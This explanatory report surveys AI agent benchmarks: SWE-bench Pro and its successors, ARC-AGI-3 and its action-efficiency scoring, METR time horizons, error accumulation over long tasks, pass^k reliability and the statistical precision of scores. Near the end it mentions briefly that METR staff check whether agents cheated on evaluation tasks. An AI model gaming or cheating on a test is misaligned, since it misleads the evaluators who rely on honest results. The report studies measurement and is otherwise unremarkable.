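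In 2025, the data company Scale AI introduced SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks. They require changes to an average of 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and one or two files in the original, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, according to Morph's *Claude benchmarks*, and is divided into a public set, a set from private commercial code and a held-out set. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, although most leading models already scored above 70% on Verified.

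### Scores in late 2026

Scores on Pro have since risen almost as high as those on Verified. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Morph gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 as 80.3%. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Fable 5.2, averaged over five trials, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects such results. Some of this rise comes from differences in harnesses. Scale AI ran its launch tests in SWE-agent, and Morph puts developers' scores in their own harnesses 15 to 30 points above those in Scale AI's standard one.

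OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement for Verified but withdrew its support in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. If so, a model can reach 93% only by passing at least three-quarters of the broken tasks, which makes the last part of the rise hard to interpret.

Several newer benchmarks replace old GitHub issues with fresh or private work. DeepSWE uses tasks and tests that people wrote specifically for it. Its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Real-SWE uses ten tasks from companies' private code, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes (Specific Labs, *Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). For ExpertCrowd-SWE, practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Pigott (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*,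 2026) selected the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

The highest scores on these benchmarks are well below those on Verified and Pro. The figure for Verified comes from the independent leaderboard vals.ai, as reported by the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

| Benchmark | Leading model | Score |
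|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.0% |
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 | 70% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |
| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |

The table is not an exact ranking of the benchmarks by difficulty, because ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit and the scores come from different harnesses and months. The DeepSWE result, for example, predates GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models.

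The order of two models can change from one benchmark to another. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, finished ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Real-SWE. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, where Pigott ran every model in the same harness, Astra scored 63.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. Real-SWE's ranking is less certain because it has only ten tasks. The seven models tested on ExpertCrowd-SWE still have considerable room to improve. On 80 of its 100 tasks, none of them earned full credit in all five attempts.

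## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

A SWE-bench agent has to find the faulty code, but the issue describes what is wrong, and the model has read a great deal of code in training. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has neither advantage. It gets a screen of coloured squares and a few controls, and has to learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

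### From static puzzles to games

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A single rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules with several steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

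ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are single-turn tests, so the solver can't ask for another example. Models took years to master them, but by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to gather its own evidence. To find out what a key does, for example, it has to press the key and compare the screen before and after. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) says that the older puzzles test adapting from one task to another, while the games test adapting within a single task.

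ARC Prize names four abilities that the games require:

- **Exploration** is acting in order to get information.
- **Modelling** is turning what the agent has seen into rules that predict what will happen next. The older puzzles also required this.
- **Goal-setting** is deciding which future state to aim for when nobody has named one.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

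One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover how to move, work out how the patrols behave, guess what counts as winning and then find a safe route.

The name "goal-setting" overstates the third ability. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the agent can see which level it is on, so it knows that there is something to achieve and can tell when it has succeeded. It has to infer the goal that the game's designer chose, which is hard, but it does not have to set its own.

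### What the agent sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Games use up to seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Many use fewer. The screen changes only when the agent acts, sometimes with a short animation, so the agent can take any amount of time between moves.

The designers tried to make sure that knowledge of other games or of human culture would not help. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, and green does not mean "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physical forces such as gravity, and things that act with a purpose. Each game has a four-character code because a name could give away the goal. The designers also checked whether games were too similar to each other. Two games failed this check if one program could solve both and was less than half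 as long as their separate solutions combined.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows how the game works without explaining it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. An agent that completes a level without understanding it is therefore likely to get stuck later.

Luck was a concern in the preview competition that ARC Prize ran in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Both it and the runner-up tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

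For the full benchmark, ARC Prize ran random players through each game for up to a million steps and required that they never win a level beyond the tutorial. It also mapped each level's reachable states and the actions connecting them, and used the map to calculate or bound the chance that random play would win. That chance could be at most 1 in 10,000, except in tutorial levels. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts, and ARC Prize accepts this because the first level counts for little in the score.

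These checks rule out winning by luck but not by systematic search. An agent that keeps track of what it has tried will do better than a random player, and with unlimited actions it might win without understanding how the game works. This is one reason the score depends on the number of actions.

ARC Prize divided the 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest and serve mainly as a demonstration. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test models that run on their developers' servers, which carries a small risk that the games leak. It keeps the other 55 fully private and uses them to decide the ARC Prize competition.

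The games are deterministic, meaning the same moves always lead to the same result, so they have to be new to the agent. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. This program is a working example of the lookup table that reduced Kim and colleagues' gain from interaction to zero. Keeping other games private prevents developers from building such a table for them, but it protects less well against models trained on many similar games.

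### How Relative Human Action Efficiency works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's action count with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls don't add to the total.

Suppose the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions. Its score for the level is

level score = (h / a)²

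up to a maximum of 1.15. An unsolved level scores zero. Without the square, an agent that needed twice as many actions as the baseline would still get 50%. With it, the agent gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

The level scores are then averaged, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on, so the hardest levels count most. Scoring each level separately also keeps a level from counting more just because it takes more actions. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about ten times as many actions as level 1. If the score used total actions, a slight inefficiency on level 6 would outweigh everything the agent did on level 1.

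Take a game with five levels, as in ARC Prize's own examples, and an agent that solves the first four:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | unsolved | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 5.14 |

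The game's score is 5.14 / 15, or 34%. The agent completed 80% of the levels, so most of the missing credit comes from its slow play on levels 2 and 4 and the heavy weight of level 5. Without the square, the agent would have scored 44%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Each game's score is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, which in this example is 10 / 15, or 66.7%. The cap doesn't change the score here, but it prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for never finishing the game.

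The formula and the surrounding text in *ARC-AGI-3* give different maximum scores for a single level. The formula caps the ratio *h / a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 1.32, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, matches the text. It squares the ratio before capping it, so a level can earn "at most 1.15".

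If an agent needs half the baseline number of actions on levels 1 to 4 and twice the baseline on level 5, it scores 85% under the current rules but would score 96.5% with the printed formula. The score in the worked example is the same either way, because its agent never beats the baseline.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human number for a level. In the example, the agent would have had 250 actions for level 5. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow could earn at most 4% for the level. This seems right for the level itself, but the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that would have understood the game after six times the human number of actions also loses the chance to play the later levels well.

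### What "humans score 100%" means

The baseline comes from members of the public tested at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize recorded 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, most of which it did not use. Ten people normally tried each game. They had not seen it before, got no instructions and had only one attempt, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. Each participant received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

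ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. This leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline reflects a typical successful player.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it changed both rules. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a very fast baseline partly measured luck. Under the cap, a person who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

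ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed every level of each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that did not meet this standard. The 100% figure does not mean that a typical person solves every game. People solved the public games, which are the easier ones, in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

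OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. A score well below 100% is expected because about half of the successful players on any level were slower than the baseline, and people who gave up early scored nothing on the later levels, which carry the most weight.

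Those people might have done better with more patience. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed, and a participant who found a game difficult could earn $5 sooner by moving on to an easier one. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of people who rushed through the games with little effort, but some milder rushing probably remains in the data.

A forum writer, momom2, called the launch comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism of the 100% is fair, because that figure describes what the best few of about ten people could do, while the AI figure is one model's average score. But the conclusion ARC Prize drew in the spring still holds under a fairer comparison, since a model that scored below 1% was far behind OpenAI's figure of 48% for the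 average tester.

momom2 also objected that the scoring hides play that is better than human. This mattered little in March, when no model came close, but it became a real limitation in September.

### From below 1% to 81% in nine months

The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose during 2026 in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes.

| Month | Model | Score |
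|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

New models brought no progress in the first few months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' reasoning in the public games with a written solution for each game. The most common failure was to observe something correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a model would notice that a key rotated an object but misunderstand how the game as a whole worked.

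Claude Opus 5 made the first large advance, solving five public games that no model had solved before and bringing the total to six of 25. According to The Decoder, it also translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do.

GPT-6 Astra doubled that score in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard harness. The 99.9% that OpenAI announced came from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

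### Astra's notes and action counts

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. In the game s5i5, which has coloured parts that grow, shrink and rotate, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists the changes in the order Astra had to make them. Another note matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performed it. In wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

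When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, Astra built a small set of programs for each game. In tu93, the maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

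With its reasoning preserved between moves and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without that efficiency, its neat notes would not prove much. An agent that tries things at random can't match this result, so it is good evidence that Astra worked out how the games functioned from only a few observations, which the models of the spring had failed to do. The comparison is also stricter than it may sound, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level.

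Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, because even a model that solved a game would probably need much more exploration than a person. They now describe instead a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model either fails to understand a game or, once it does, plays about as efficiently as people. Slow but successful play is still typical of brute-force programs.

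The score barely shows how far ahead Astra got, because each level is capped at 1.15 points. Completing a level in half the baseline number of actions would earn 4 points without the cap, but using only 7% fewer actions than the baseline already earns the maximum. A future model could halve Astra's action counts without any visible change in its score. momom2 was right about this, and ARC Prize had to publish the action counts separately to show what Astra had achieved.

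An agent can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says a perfect score means the AI matched or beat the baseline on all of them. In the five-level example, an agent that earned the maximum on the first four levels could take 59 actions on the last, against a baseline of 50, and still score 100%.

Action efficiency also leaves out the cost of the model's reasoning. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus the $5 for a solution. Astra needed less experience with the games than people did but cost far more, so whether it learned "as efficiently" as a person depends on whether one counts actions or money.

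### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a system uses actions as efficiently as humans do in games the system has never seen. Astra did so, and ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "a noticeable step-function change", but not AGI.

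Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world. They are small and deterministic, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. Real work often has none of these features. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a top score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

This is consistent with ARC Prize's use of the low scores in the spring as evidence that AGI did not yet exist, though it can look like moving the goalposts. To meet the definition, a system must be able to learn simple games that people can learn, but that is only one requirement among many.

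The results of the 2026 competition came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with its reasoning preserved between moves. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Entrants in the competition had limited hardware and no internet access. Tufa Labs, whose StochasticGoose had won the preview in 2025, came first with 72.56%. The grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder built this system specifically for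 the competition, so its score doesn't measure the same thing as Astra's. It does show that learning these games no longer requires the largest commercial models.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas.

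## Long tasks and repeated runs: how errors add up

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a task of 200 steps, it is 13%.

Most mistakes don't ruin a task, however. When SWE-agent's searches for "--notes" in the pylint code returned an error, it searched for "notes" and found what it needed. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Without repairs, it would need 99.9% step accuracy to do as well. An agent's score therefore depends on both step accuracy and error recovery, and a tester has to read the trajectories to separate the two.

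Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands an ARC-AGI-3 game will keep making bad moves until it corrects the misunderstanding, and the models that Laban and colleagues tested in conversations kept relying on their early wrong answers. Recovery is then less likely than the assumed 90%. But if most mistakes fall in a few hard tasks, more of the other attempts are flawless, so an agent that never recovers from mistakes could still succeed more than 37% of the time. The chance of recovery also depends on the kind of mistake, because an agent can rewrite a line of code but may not be able to take back a refund.

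### Slips in carrying out a plan

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied only the second kind of failure by giving models the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. For example, "apple" (12) followed by "grape" (−5) would take the total from 0 to 12 to 7.

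Five of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and a single-step test would not have shown this difference.

Sinha and colleagues also derived a formula from the simple model without recovery. If *p* is the step accuracy, the chance of success falls to *s* after

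H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, *H* is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of achievable tasks keeps growing.

In the experiment, though, step accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones, and varied the share that were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so this further drop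 was not just one wrong total carried forward.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Very large models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost little accuracy from length alone over 100 turns, but still made more mistakes after seeing their own wrong answers.

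Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, this would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini.

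More recent evidence suggests that reasoning does not fully protect a model from the effect of length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open reasoning models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop, although for one model they added only 144 tokens.

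The running-total task shows how errors accumulate but leaves out most of what would let an agent recover. The environment never reveals a mistake, and correcting one doesn't improve the main score. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare real tasks, because one agent may do with one command what takes another ten. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt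 than an ordinary average. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.

METR then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this in early 2025, with 50% success at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes.

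The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR requires each task to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

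From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, or every 196 days in METR's January estimate (2026). Growth has since accelerated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier seven-month rate. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

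METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. Its human testers were new to each task, much like new hires or freelancers, and people who know the project would probably be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier set of tasks because it contained too few long ones.

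The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect a small or a large gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

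### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR's curve shows how success falls with task length, but not why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is the simple model from the start of this section, with minutes instead of steps. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, because the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount.

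The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

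Ord's main evidence was that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with only one adjustable number, the half-life, instead of two. His curve also predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15. The 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. A half-life would imply equal doubling times, but so would any curve that keeps its shape as it stretches, so this is weak evidence.

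If the constant-failure-rate model is right, long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better than the model predicts. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but that combining results from people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

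Later curve fits suggest that the failure rate isn't constant during a task. According to Zhao, Hamilton (2026) used a curve that lets the rate change and found that it fell over the course of a task for leading models, and fell even more for people. Ord then concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment.

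That conclusion is also uncertain, because METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks. If the hourly failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would complete 0.7⁴, or 24%, of four-hour tasks. It actually completes 66% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, an average of 36%. The hourly failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it stays constant within each task.

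Ord had noted this possibility in his original paper. Zhao proves that any METR curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Failure rates that rise during each task could also produce the same curve. A better fit to the curve therefore can't show whether the failure rate within each task is constant.

Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once, since both require two hours of work. Likewise, four successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a four-hour task. So the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, where a single run succeeds half the time. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the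 fraction was more than two-fifths. Read this way, the result suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

But this calculation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. In Zhao's own experiments, models made more mistakes on the same first steps when the task was longer. To learn how the failure rate changes, researchers need to record whether the agent is still on track at fixed points during a task, not only whether it succeeds at the end.

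Ord's half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for average success rates, but it isn't good evidence that agents fail to recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's time-horizon paper, attributes much of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

### Success at least once and success every time

An average score also conceals how the failures are spread across tasks. Two measures bring this out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, both averaged over the tasks. If an agent has the chance *p* of completing a task and its attempts are independent, then for that task

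pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table compares an agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task with one that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Which agent is better depends on whether its attempts can be checked before they take effect. If a programmer or a reliable set of tests can pick out a correct solution, the first agent is more useful, because at least one of its eight attempts is almost always correct. If every attempt takes effect immediately, as when an agent pays refunds, the second is easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which requests it can't handle and give those to a person.

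Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. With METR's usual six attempts, that gives a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. If each attempt had been a coin toss, they would have been 2% and 98%. Zhao notes that in METR's data as a whole, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with roughly 60% if the runs had been independent.

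To measure pass^k accurately, testers have to run each task at least *k* times and calculate the result task by task. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. Raising the average score to the power *k* is not an accurate substitute. For the second agent in the table, it would give 17% instead of 80%.

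*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly many times. The simulated customer's wording changes between runs, but the correct outcome stays the same. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average score to separate consistency from ability. The ratios for the two agents in the table are 0.21 and 1.

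In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each task they calculated (2p̂ − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

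Consistency was low for all the models. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

The study also calculated an overall reliability score, which combined consistency with robustness to reworded instructions and technical faults, and with how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over the two years, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while average success rates rose much more. An agent can therefore become more capable without becoming much more predictable. The evidence is fairly narrow, however, because the study used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and its models are older than GPT-6 Astra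 and Claude Fable 5.2.

More recent models can still struggle to complete hard tasks every time. On 80 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, no model earned full credit on all five attempts, so no model's pass^5 can exceed 20% if only full credit counts as success. These tasks are deliberately difficult, and pass^5 would probably be higher on everyday work.

### How precise an agent score is

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the work an agent might face, and the sample is often small. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks once each and solves 80. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically lies from the agent's true success rate, is

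√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples of tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With only 26 tasks, as in Rabanser and colleagues' airline test, the interval for a score of 80% would run from about 65% to 95%. Narrowing it to two points on either side would take more than 1,500 tasks.

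Suppose a second agent solves 75 of the same 100 tasks. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the interval for the first agent's lead runs from −7 to 17 points, so the second agent could well be better. Comparing the agents task by task is more precise. If the first agent alone solved 8 tasks and the second alone solved 3, the interval narrows to about −1 to 11 points. It still includes zero, so a five-point lead on 100 tasks may be due to chance.

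Repeating each task five times reduces the margin of error only if the agent's results vary between runs. For the agent with an 80% chance on every task, this gives 500 separate results and cuts the margin from about 8 points to 3.5. Repeats add no information about the agent that always solves the same tasks, so its margin stays at about 8 points. To learn how well that agent would do on other tasks, testers need new tasks rather than more runs.

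Some of the variation between runs comes from the computers running the models. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token, to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Results still varied, because small rounding differences and changes in server load can change which token the model chooses. In an agent test, one different token can mean a different command, which may change every later observation.

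Adding tasks or runs takes money and time. Five runs like GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $94,000. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to fix broken tasks and check whether agents cheated. Timing people is also slow, since having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take a total of 3,200 hours.

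The shortage of long tasks makes estimates for the strongest models especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved so much of the test that the few remaining long tasks largely determined the result.

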